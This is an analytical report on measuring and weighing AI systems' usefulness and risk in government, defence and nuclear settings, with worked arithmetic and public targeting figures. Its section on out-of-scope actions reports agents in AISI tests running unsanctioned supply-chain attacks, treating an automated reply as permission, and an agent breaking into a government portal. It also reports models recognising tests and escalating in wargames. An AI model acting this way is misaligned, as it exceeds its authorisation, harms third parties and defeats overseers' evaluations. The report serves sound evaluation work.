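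The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long trial in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to scan their own published code for weaknesses. They made 407 findings, some critical, and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 a finding before staff time. If each finding took two hours to check at £50 an hour (both numbers invented), checking would cost about £41,000, three times as much as the models. Some of the findings were weaknesses that the organisations already knew about and had guarded against. The government concluded that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can confirm them, and that a high benchmark score does not necessarily lead to real repairs. It didn't report how many findings the same staff would have made with a conventional scan, so the trial doesn't measure how much the models improved on existing methods.

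### Mystic Depot

The Pentagon has no comparable measures for most of its other work. It lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for new benchmarks through a programme called Mystic Depot. They also sought an "evaluation harness", software that connects to any AI system, sets it tasks and scores the results.

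According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026), the harness had to work on unclassified, classified and isolated networks, simulate poor communications and launch automated attacks on the model under test. The notice also required comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Michael Peck, a defence journalist, quoted its requirement that the harness give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors."

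ExecutiveGov reported that the benchmarks had to break each mission into measurable tasks, resist gaming, and use openly available models to set baselines. Such baselines show whether an expensive product beats a free one but not whether either helps the unit, so the comparison with people working alone matters more. The notice also left the hardest work to the bidders, who would have to propose how to judge answers to open-ended tasks.

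Companies had until 24 March to respond. The two agencies do not appear to have announced a contract or published results since, although work on classified networks could proceed without an announcement.

### Invented facts and inconsistent advice

Language models sometimes state invented facts as fluently as true ones. To measure how often, an evaluator can split a model's reports into separate claims and check each against the source material. The error rate depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts claims or reports. If 1 per cent of claims are false and each report contains 40 claims, about a third of reports will contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.99^40), assuming that the errors are independent. A vendor could quote either figure. Neither figure separates a wrong page number from a wrong name on an arrest list, so the evaluator should count serious errors separately.

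Checking every claim by hand is slow, so evaluators often use a second model as a judge, but the judge also makes errors. In the same example, a judge that catches 80 per cent of false claims and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of true ones would flag 2.8 per cent of claims as false, nearly three times the real figure. People therefore need to check a sample of the claims it accepts as well as those it rejects.

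A model can also give different advice about the same situation. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models by repeatedly asking them for written advice in a fictional crisis. All five gave answers that differed in meaning as well as in wording. An agency can run a similar check on its own questions. If a model recommends a blockade in 14 of 20 attempts and negotiation in the other 6, two officers who consult it separately will get conflicting advice about 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Consistent advice isn't necessarily good, but low consistency is a warning that any single answer depends partly on chance.

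### Simulated crises

Researchers have also tested whether models escalate conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they chose an action on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose to give in, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the 21 games.

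The 95 per cent is the share of games that included at least one decision to use nuclear weapons, not the probability that a model would start a nuclear war. A game with many turns offers many chances to make that decision. If each turn had a 15 per cent chance of nuclear use, for example, 86 per cent of twelve-turn games would include it. The rate also depends on the rules. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was restrained when play was open-ended but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. The games also put models in command, whereas an agency would more probably use one to advise a person who could reject its proposals.

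Giving people and models the same wargame helps to show which behavior comes from the model and which comes from the game. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same fictional US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed significantly when the scenario changed. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence that the method is useful than of how current systems behave.

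An agency can use simulated escalation rates to compare two models in the same game, or to see whether new instructions make one model more cautious. These rates can't predict how often a model's advice would lead to escalation in a real crisis, because that also depends on who reads the advice, what other advice they receive and how the opponent reacts. There are too few real crises to check the simulations against.

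### Actions outside an agent's authorised scope

An agent can cause harm by doing something nobody authorised. In July 2026, AISI found agents doing this in its own tests, which gave them real internet access with their cyber safeguards disabled. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a review of 122 runs by seven models found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. About 8 per cent of runs were affected, but calculating a rate for each model would require the number of runs each one made.

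AISI then built a simulation to measure one serious kind of violation, an attack on outside software that the test's target might use. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes putting models into 100 scenarios, normally five times each. Each scenario was a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and the model appeared to have internet access. The models could not reach any real systems, and the researchers had turned off GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards.

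| Model and instructions | Runs that reached the most severe stage |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard wording | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard wording | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5, standard wording (fewer scenarios) | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ten scenarios with the most violations in early tests | 26 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the same ten, with explicit limits | 4 of 49 |

The decimal figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs reached their limit before the model finished, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

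The explicit limits were one added sentence that ruled out anything not listed as in scope. It cut the rate from 52 to 8 per cent, a large effect for such a simple safeguard. The comparison is fair because both sets of runs used the same scenarios. But the 8 per cent is 4 in 49, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 20 per cent, so clear instructions can't be the only safeguard.

Asking for approval didn't work reliably either. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it treated that reply as permission in 44 per cent of runs. An approval step is a safeguard only if a person, or a rule that can refuse, answers the request.

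OpenAI, by contrast, describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be accurate, because a model may respect limits in most work and break them when every permitted route has failed, which is the situation AISI created. An agency that knew only one set of results could easily choose the wrong model.

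To estimate its own risk, an agency needs to know how often its agents get into such a situation. Suppose that it gives them 10,000 tasks a year, that 1 per cent resemble AISI's scenarios, and that other safeguards block 95 per cent of attempted violations. At AISI's rate of 29 per cent, about 1.5 violations a year would get through. If only 0.1 per cent of tasks resembled the scenarios, about one would get through every seven years. The agency can estimate the share of tasks that resemble the scenarios from its logs, but not from published tests.

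Violations also happen outside simulations. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics and opened non-public files. Calculating the rate of such incidents would also require a count of the tasks that agents completed without incident.

### When a model recognises a test

A test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in service if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test runs without leaving its authorised scope. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on its violation rate is 1 in 1,000. But if the agent recognised 90 per cent of the runs as tests and stayed within its limits for that reason, only the other 300 are evidence of its behaviour in service, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If the evaluator does not know how many runs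 the agent recognised, they cannot calculate a bound for its behaviour in service.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that the target was simulated, so AISI's 29 per cent may overstate how often the model would attack real systems. Souly and colleagues found such statements more often in its reasoning than in that of the two older models. This may explain part of its higher rate, but they couldn't tell how much.

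A model's stated reasons are also unreliable evidence of what caused its behaviour. In one case, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that a string was fake because it had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. In other cases, the model attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a simulation doesn't establish what caused its behaviour either, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. AISI's tools also sometimes missed the mentions GPT-6 Astra did make.

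An evaluator can estimate the effect by running the same task in more and less realistic versions. If violations become more common as realism improves, the cruder test understated the danger, and if they become rarer, it overstated it. Security agencies can build more realistic versions than most outside testers can, because they can replay their own past tasks on a copy of the network and intercept any action before it reaches a real system.

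## How can usefulness be weighed against risk when the probabilities are poorly known?

An agency that has measured what a system contributes and how often it fails still has to decide whether to use it. The standard method is expected utility, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. In an invented example, if each use of a system gains 1 unit, each failure loses 500, and the failure rate is p, then the expected value of a use is 1 − 500p.

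That value is zero when the failure rate p is 0.2 per cent, which is the break-even point. By the rule of three, about 1,500 trials without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 0.2 per cent.

A mistake about usefulness matters as much as a mistake about harm. If the system really gains only half a unit per use, perhaps because the trial compared it with a weak baseline, the break-even rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the number of trials needed doubles. The choice of unit doesn't matter, because the break-even rate depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. A government that dreads one disaster more than many small losses of the same total size can count the disaster as a larger loss.

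### Stating an exchange rate

Net benefit analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006, applies the same reasoning to false alarms and missed cases. Officials first state how many false alarms they would accept to find one more real case. Call that number k. Then:

net benefit = true positives − (false positives / k)

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass a military checkpoint in a month, and 20 of them carry hidden weapons (the numbers are invented). The guards can rely on their own judgement, use a screening tool at either of two thresholds, or search every vehicle.

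| Method | Weapons found | Needless searches | Net benefit, k = 40 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards' judgement | 8 | 200 | 3 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Tool, high threshold | 14 | 500 | 1.5 | 9 | 13 |
| Tool, low threshold | 17 | 1,400 | −18 | 3 | 14.2 |
| Search every vehicle | 20 | 9,980 | −230 | −80 | 0 |

With the high threshold, the tool finds 6 more weapons than the guards do and causes 300 more needless searches, or 50 for each extra weapon. The low threshold finds another 3 weapons, with 300 more needless searches for each. The high threshold is therefore best if k, the number of needless searches worth accepting to find one more weapon, is between 50 and 300. Two officials who put k at 80 and 250 would both choose the high threshold.

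The formula gives every needless search the same weight, although the thousandth in a day might close the checkpoint. It also leaves out rarer harms, such as a guard shooting a driver because of a false alarm, unless someone converts them into the same unit.

### Comparing options without a common unit

Officials who won't convert lives or liberties into a common unit can plot each option's usefulness against its residual risk. Here are five invented ways of running the tool that ranks incoming reports:

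| Option | Extra relevant reports a day | Expected serious errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0 | 0 |
| New tool, full human review | 8 | 0.2 |
| New tool, sample review | 15 | 0.5 |
| New tool, no review | 16 | 3 |
| Old tool, sample review | 12 | 0.8 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The new tool with sample review dominates the old tool, so the agency can discard the old one without deciding how many reports an error is worth. The remaining four options form the usefulness-risk frontier, where choosing a more useful option always means accepting more risk. The frontier doesn't determine which option is best, but it shows how much risk comes with each gain in usefulness. For example, dropping the sample review would gain 1 report a day and add 2.5 serious errors a year, which few officials would accept.

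Dominance becomes less helpful as the number of measures grows. If two options score independently on each measure, one is better on every measure half the time with two measures but only 3 per cent of the time with six. A finding of dominance is also only as reliable as the estimates behind it. The gap between 0.5 and 0.8 errors a year could easily be due to chance.

Multi-criteria scoring produces a winner, but removing an option can change which one wins. Officials score each option on each measure, often from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, and add the scores using weights. With equal weights, the four options on the frontier score 50, 72, 89 and 50, so sample review wins. If officials rule out "no review" as too dangerous and rescore the other three, the scores become 50, 57 and 50, and full review wins, even though the estimates and weights are the same.

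The result changed because removing the riskiest option shrank the risk scale. The 50 per cent weight had covered a difference of 3 errors a year but now covered a difference of 0.5, so the number of reports a day that counted as much as one error a year rose from about 5 to 30. Scoring therefore does involve an exchange rate between errors and reports, and officials should set it directly.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

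All these methods need a failure rate, but the evidence often supports only a range. The system with a break-even rate of 0.2 per cent is worth using at any failure rate between 0.02 and 0.15 per cent. If the range is 0.05 to 0.6 per cent, the expected value of a use could be from +0.75 to −2, and the agency needs either more evidence or a rule for deciding without it.

A single probability can also hide how much anyone knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. One side is known to have a star, so the belief, which is the strength of the evidence that a roll will show a star, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, so the plausibility is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. A person asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible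 sides has a star, but that number would not show the gap.

An evaluator could report a failure rate in the same way. Suppose the evidence gives 10 per cent support to the claim that the rate is above break-even and 50 per cent to the claim that it is below. The other 40 per cent is ignorance. The belief that the system fails too often is then 10 per cent, and the plausibility is 50 per cent, which is the 10 per cent support plus the 40 per cent ignorance. Lohn wants officials to ask how strong the evidence is that an AI catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He was not writing about decisions to deploy a particular system, but the same two questions suit those decisions too.

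The arithmetic for combining experts' judgements is less dependable. Suppose one expert is 99 per cent sure that a fault lies in the sensor, another is 99 per cent sure that it lies in the map, and each sees a 1 per cent chance that it lies in the software. Under Dempster's rule, the best-known way to combine such evidence, the fault is certainly in the software, because that is the only explanation both experts consider possible. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out this problem in 1979. When experts disagree sharply, the agency should look at their separate answers.

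### Decision rules that disagree

Suppose the system with a gain of 1 and a loss of 500 has a failure rate of either 0.1 per cent, with probability 0.9, or 0.6 per cent, with probability 0.1. Each use is then worth +0.5 in the first case or −2 in the second, and not using the system is worth 0.

| Rule | How it works | Deploy | Don't deploy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average the outcomes by probability | +0.25 | 0 | Deploy |
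| Equal probabilities | Treat both rates as equally likely | −0.75 | 0 | Don't |
| Worst case | Compare the worst outcomes | −2 | 0 | Don't |
| Minimax regret | Compare the largest possible regrets | 2 | 0.5 | Don't |

Regret is the difference between what the agency gets and what it could have got if it had known the true rate. If it deploys and the rate is high, its regret is the 2 units it loses. If it doesn't deploy and the rate is low, its regret is the 0.5 units it misses.

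Deploying the system has positive expected utility as long as the probability of the high failure rate is below 20 per cent. If an agency knows only that this probability is between 5 and 30 per cent, the expected utility could be anywhere from +0.375 to −0.25. Under one cautious rule, the agency would judge the system by its lowest expected utility and reject it.

The worst-case and regret rules do not use probabilities, so they would reject the system even if the chance of the high rate were one in a million. Their results also depend on which possibilities the analyst includes. Expected utility does use probabilities, but it gives a guess of 10 per cent the same weight as a measured 10 per cent.

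"Don't deploy" is safe in this table only because its value is 0 in both cases. The people who would otherwise do the work also make mistakes, and if those could reduce value by 3 units per use, an agency following the worst-case rule would choose the system. An agency that calls a rule cautious should check that it has also considered the worst case without the system.

### What a test is worth

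An agency that could learn the true failure rate before deciding would deploy only if the rate were low. It would expect 0.45 units per use (0.9 × 0.5) instead of 0.25. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.20 units per use, or 2,000 units over 10,000 uses, and no test of the failure rate can be worth more than that.

Real tests are worth less because their results can mislead. In 1,000 trials, the agency should expect about one failure if the failure rate is low and six if it is high, and it does best to deploy if it sees three or fewer. It would then reject a good system 2 per cent of the time and accept a bad one 15 per cent of the time. This test is worth about 1,600 units. A test of 100 trials, with deployment only if there are no failures, is worth about 480.

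The first hundred trials are therefore worth nearly 5 units each, and the next nine hundred are worth little more than 1 each. A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision, so there is good reason to write down in advance which results would change it.

These values depend on the 10 per cent probability that the agency assigned to the high failure rate. At 5 per cent, perfect information would be worth 1,000 units, and at 20 per cent, where the two choices are equally good on average, it would be worth 4,000.

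### Robust decision making and info-gap analysis

Two methods avoid the need to assign probabilities. In robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, analysts test each option against many plausible futures to find the conditions in which it does badly. They then change the option to cope with those conditions and test it again.

A small version of this analysis uses five failure rates (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 per cent), five losses per failure (100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 units) and a fixed gain of 1 unit per use. Of the 25 combinations, the expected loss per use is smaller than the gain in 11, equal to it in 4 and larger in 10. Nine of those last ten involve losses of at least 500 units per failure. The agency can therefore conclude, without knowing the failure rate, that restricting the system to work where a failure loses no more than 250 units would leave 10 combinations,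 only 1 of which has an expected net loss.

In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016), Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND demonstrated the method by choosing a mix of air-delivered munitions. The main objection to the method is that the 25 combinations are not equally likely, so "10 out of 25" is not a probability, and whoever picks the ranges can make an option look better or worse. The method also can't include a future that nobody imagined. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI even the list of possible events is incomplete. It proposes that analysts systematically invent catastrophic scenarios before anyone assigns losses and probabilities to them.

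Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong a best estimate can be before the result falls below an acceptable minimum. Suppose the best estimate of the failure rate is 0.1 per cent and the agency wants at least to break even. The true rate can then be up to 2 times the estimate. If an added safeguard cuts the gain to 0.7 units per use and the estimated failure rate to 0.05 per cent, the expected value at the best estimate falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.45, but the true rate can now be up to 2.8 times the estimate. An agency that mainly wants to avoid a loss should add the safeguard.

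Moffitt, Stranlund and Field used the method in *Inspections to Avert Terrorism* (2005) to study how many shipping containers to inspect for a terrorist weapon when nobody knows the probability of an attack. They found that inspecting more containers did not always make the result more robust, because inspections also cost money.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap analysis considers only values near an estimate that may be badly wrong, which makes it a local version of the worst-case rule. In the earlier illustration, the high failure rate was six times the low one, well beyond a factor of 2 or 2.8. Comparing factors also assumes that both estimates are equally trustworthy, but the estimate for a new safeguard is probably less trustworthy.

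### Learning by using the system in stages

Staged deployment lets an agency learn from real work while limiting how much it can lose. Suppose the agency in the two-rate illustration uses the system 1,000 times and continues to 10,000 only if it sees three or fewer failures.

| Plan for 10,000 uses | If the failure rate is low | If it is high | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully at once | +5,000 | −20,000 | +2,500 |
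| Stop to review after 1,000 | +4,900 | −4,700 | +3,950 |
| Know the rate in advance | +5,000 | 0 | +4,500 |

The review provides most of the value of perfect information and cuts the average loss from a bad system by three quarters. It works only if staff notice failures quickly and somebody has the authority to stop using the system.

Staged deployment also requires failures that are fairly frequent and small enough to bear individually. If failures are a thousand times rarer and a thousand times more damaging, the rate is 1 or 6 in a million and each failure loses 500,000 units. Each use is still worth +0.5 or −2 units on average. But after 10,000 uses without a failure, the probability that the system has the high rate has fallen only from 10 to 9.6 per cent. The agency has learned almost nothing, and the first informative event is a loss of 500,000 units. Stages also do little to limit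 harm that can't be undone, since a single exposure of a list of informants is enough to cause it.

Results from early stages can mislead in other ways. These stages usually involve simple tasks, restricted access and keen staff, and an opponent may wait until everyone relies on the system before attacking it. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes an agent trained to reach a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the course, so the agent learned to go right. Its record was perfect until the coin was placed elsewhere, and it still went right. *Off Target* also predicts growing pressure to give systems wider access as they become more capable, so people may use a good record at one stage to justify the next, even though it is weak evidence of how the system will perform there.

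The information the agency records at each stage matters as much as the number of failures. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue from civilian workplaces that managers can't learn from benchmark scores whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework, or whether employees are losing skills. The agency can answer such questions for one office with a pilot, but it can compare offices only if they all collect the same information.

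### The cost of delay

Testing and staging delay a system's benefits. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, January 2026) instructs senior leaders, under the heading "Speed Wins", to accept the judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means that a system pursues the objectives its users intend. The unclassified memo gives no estimate of either risk.

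The memo orders metrics for how fast the department deploys AI and calls for vendors' latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a Navy strategy makes the same trade-off. A critic in Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that the department measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. The criticism is only partly fair, because the memo also orders metrics of mission impact and ties future funding mainly to these and to usage.

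The arguments for adopting AI quickly have some merit. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that a shrinking workforce could leave the Pentagon with too few people to work in the old way and without the tools to work in a new one. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one side argued that falling behind technologically was the most dangerous risk. Models also go out of date. If a model is replaced after four months, a two-month test takes up half the time it could have been in use.

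To support the department's claim, someone would have to estimate at least:

- how much better the mission goes each month with the system than with the baseline
- how many months each safeguard or test actually adds
- how much an opponent gains during that time, and whether the ground can be recovered
- how much harm the extra testing would prevent
- how often a rushed system fails or loses its users' trust, which causes delays of its own.

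In the two-rate illustration, suppose the 10,000 uses are spread evenly over a year, after which a newer system takes over. Deploying at once is worth 2,500 units. Running the 1,000-trial test first would be worth about 4,100 units if it took no time, but each month of waiting reduces that value by about 340 units. Testing first is therefore better than deploying at once if the test takes less than about 4.7 months. If an opponent's progress reduces the value by a further 500 units for each month of delay, the limit falls to 1.9 months. Even without that further loss, staged deployment, which is worth 3,950 units and involves no delay, is better than testing first if the test takes longer than about two weeks.

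The relevant comparison is between one more month of testing and one more month of use. Even if slowness in general is far more dangerous than misalignment, a three-week test could still be worthwhile. The answer also depends on the system. It is much easier to believe that delay does more harm than error for software that schedules aircraft maintenance than for software that picks targets.

Critics dispute the assumption that testing and speed are opposed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that commanders field only what has passed a test they trust, and that operators bypass systems they distrust. They report that the department cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025 and then missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They don't measure how much faster adoption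 would be with better testing, though the DARPA pilot who switched off his AI assistant is an example of an operator bypassing a distrusted system.

Kane and Chaudhry's best evidence concerns a different source of delay, security certification. Certifying that software is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, longer than the working life of the system in the illustration. They would speed this up through provisional approvals and continuous monitoring, while keeping a separate check on whether the model does what its vendor claims. If their timings are right, the department could save far more time on paperwork than it would lose by testing.

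CNAS calls the strategy's urgency appropriate but warns that a misaligned system can look good in tests and do more harm as it becomes more capable. In that case, a short test would reveal little, and the value of waiting would depend on whether better tests are coming. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether the evidence is likely to arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone can produce it sooner.

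### Nuclear command and control

The methods above are hardest to apply to nuclear command, control and communications, the network that warns of an attack and carries orders to the forces. An error there could cause harm that no gain in efficiency would outweigh, and nobody can measure how likely such an error is.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949 puts only a weak limit on the probability of one. If each year is treated as an independent trial, that record is compatible with an annual probability of nearly 4 per cent. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the absence of great-power war during the Cold War reflected successful crisis management rather than low risk. For a hypothetical war that kills 100 million people, an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 means an average of 10,000 deaths a year,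 and a probability of 1 in 1 million means 100.

AI could change that probability in either direction. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives the optimists' case that more accurate early warning would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, making an accidental war less likely and a surprise attack less tempting. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognise that a warning comes from a faulty sensor. But she notes that judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that greater reliance on AI could itself cause false alarms and missed attacks.

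Fewer false alarms don't necessarily make a mistaken launch less likely. If a warning system raises ten serious false alarms in a decade and officers believe 1 per cent of them, they believe an average of 0.1 false alarms per decade. If AI cuts the number to one, but officers have come to trust the system and have a 20 per cent chance of believing that alarm, the average doubles to 0.2. These numbers are invented, but over-reliance does tend to grow with a system's accuracy. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes testing the software with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

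None of the decision rules settles whether the agency should use AI here. Expected utility depends almost entirely on whether AI raises or lowers the probability of war, and no feasible test could detect a change of one in a million. The worst-case rule, which ruled out the system in the earlier illustration, gives a tie here because nuclear war is the worst outcome with or without AI. Minimax regret gives no clear answer either, since both choices could lead to great regret.

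An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. States couldn't verify a strict limit by observation, since showing that the annual probability is below one in a million would take about 3 million years without an accident. Engineers could still use the limit to set targets for individual components, as they do in aviation, but adding up those targets would miss failures that affect several components at once.

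Existing political commitments concern who makes the decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising nuclear launches, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports a broader understanding between Xi and Donald Trump, with no explanation of how either government would enforce it. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that such promises do not address the harder problem that AI elsewhere in the command and control network could give leaders false confidence in the information they use to decide.

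Agencies can make more progress by sorting uses by how an error could lead to a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) names predictive maintenance as one area where AI could make the nuclear enterprise more efficient. The Federation of American Scientists puts modelling of ageing warheads at the lower-risk end, though a poorly secured model could leak weapons data. It puts early warning and decision support at the higher-risk end. It also warns that AI able to track another country's nuclear forces could start an arms race, so a system that is useful to its owner can still raise the risk for everyone.

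Even within early warning, a system's design can limit the kind of error that AI introduces. A program that can only cast doubt on an alarm, for instance by reporting that a sensor is faulty, can't raise a false alarm, but it could lead officers to dismiss a real one. The merit of this trade-off depends on whether the country's forces could survive a first strike. If they could, its leaders can wait for confirmation, and wrongly dismissing a warning does less harm than wrongly believing one.

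## What do the public figures on AI-assisted targeting show?

Armed forces have used AI to help choose targets in several wars, but most of the public figures measure speed or volume rather than accuracy. The few error rates come from tests with one US Army corps and from anonymous Israeli officers, and neither country appears to have published an error rate for its strikes.

### Maven's accuracy

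In Project Maven's first combat trials, its algorithm analysed drone video. After a week, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Neither source gave a figure for human analysts doing the same job.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that, in tests, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as snow. The 80 and 60 per cent figures for Maven probably come from tests with different images and objects, so the drop doesn't show that Maven got worse. The Kyiv Independent, reporting on Maven's use in Ukraine, cited Bloomberg's view that the technology was improving but still needed a lot of work.

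Two years later, Livingstone (2026) repeated the figure of about 60 per cent in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, though it was probably out of date by then. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a 90-day cycle in which developers updated the software and soldiers tried it out. Soldiers told her they had seen an algorithm do worse as the weather changed, and that the developers then improved it. She gives no accuracy figures from before or after the improvement.

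The 2024 comparison also omits the number of images, the number of false alarms and any result for soldiers using Maven. Their result would depend on how they used it. If both figures are recall and the errors are unrelated, soldiers who look at every image and use Maven to point out objects they overlooked could find up to 94 per cent (1 − 0.16 × 0.4). Under the same assumptions, soldiers who look only at what Maven flags would find about 50 per cent (0.6 × 0.84), far fewer than without it.

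### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Probasco is also the source of the best-known claim about staff savings. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines Maven's detections with other data and passes targets from analysts to commanders to firing units. The corps' targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this the most striking public measure of the system's productivity.

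The evidence behind the claim is thin. Probasco interviewed soldiers, Pentagon staff and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. She doesn't define "performance" or report how often either cell chose a wrong target. The exercises used practice targets, so a mistake could not kill a civilian. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and the 20 people in the cell don't include their engineers. Satellites and communications also improved over those two decades, so Maven can't account for the whole difference. A better baseline would be the same corps running the same exercise without Maven.

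Army leaders hope the system will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The pace of the campaign against Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* includes a joint US-Israeli total from Pentagon officials for the first two weeks. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, estimated the total for the first 100 hours, and Al-Monitor (2026) relayed a CSIS estimate of the later pace of US strikes.

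| Period | Forces | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | US | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| First 100 hours | US and Israel | About 4,000 | About 1,000 |
| First 14 days | US and Israel | Over 15,000 | About 1,070 |
| After three weeks | US | No total | 300 to 500 |
| All 38 days | US | Over 13,000 | About 340 |

The first day was about three times as busy as the average day, although US forces had the same software throughout. According to CSIS, the pace fell because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and planners probably added targets more slowly after working through the original list. The first-day count therefore partly measures how many targets planners had prepared in advance and how many aircraft and missiles were ready.

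Estimates of how much AI raised the pace depend on the baseline. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which implies an earlier pace of just under 500 a day. CSIS may have meant how many targets staff could process rather than how many a whole force could strike, but it doesn't say. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a claim from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that the programme has reached 5,000 targets in a day. No US daily total published for the Iran campaign is close to that.

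The number of targets attributed to AI also grew as writers repeated it. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude, had "suggested hundreds of targets". Kane and Chaudhry cite the same Post article for the statement that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used the two systems to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets". No public count distinguishes between finding a new target, ranking one already in a database and displaying one on a map.

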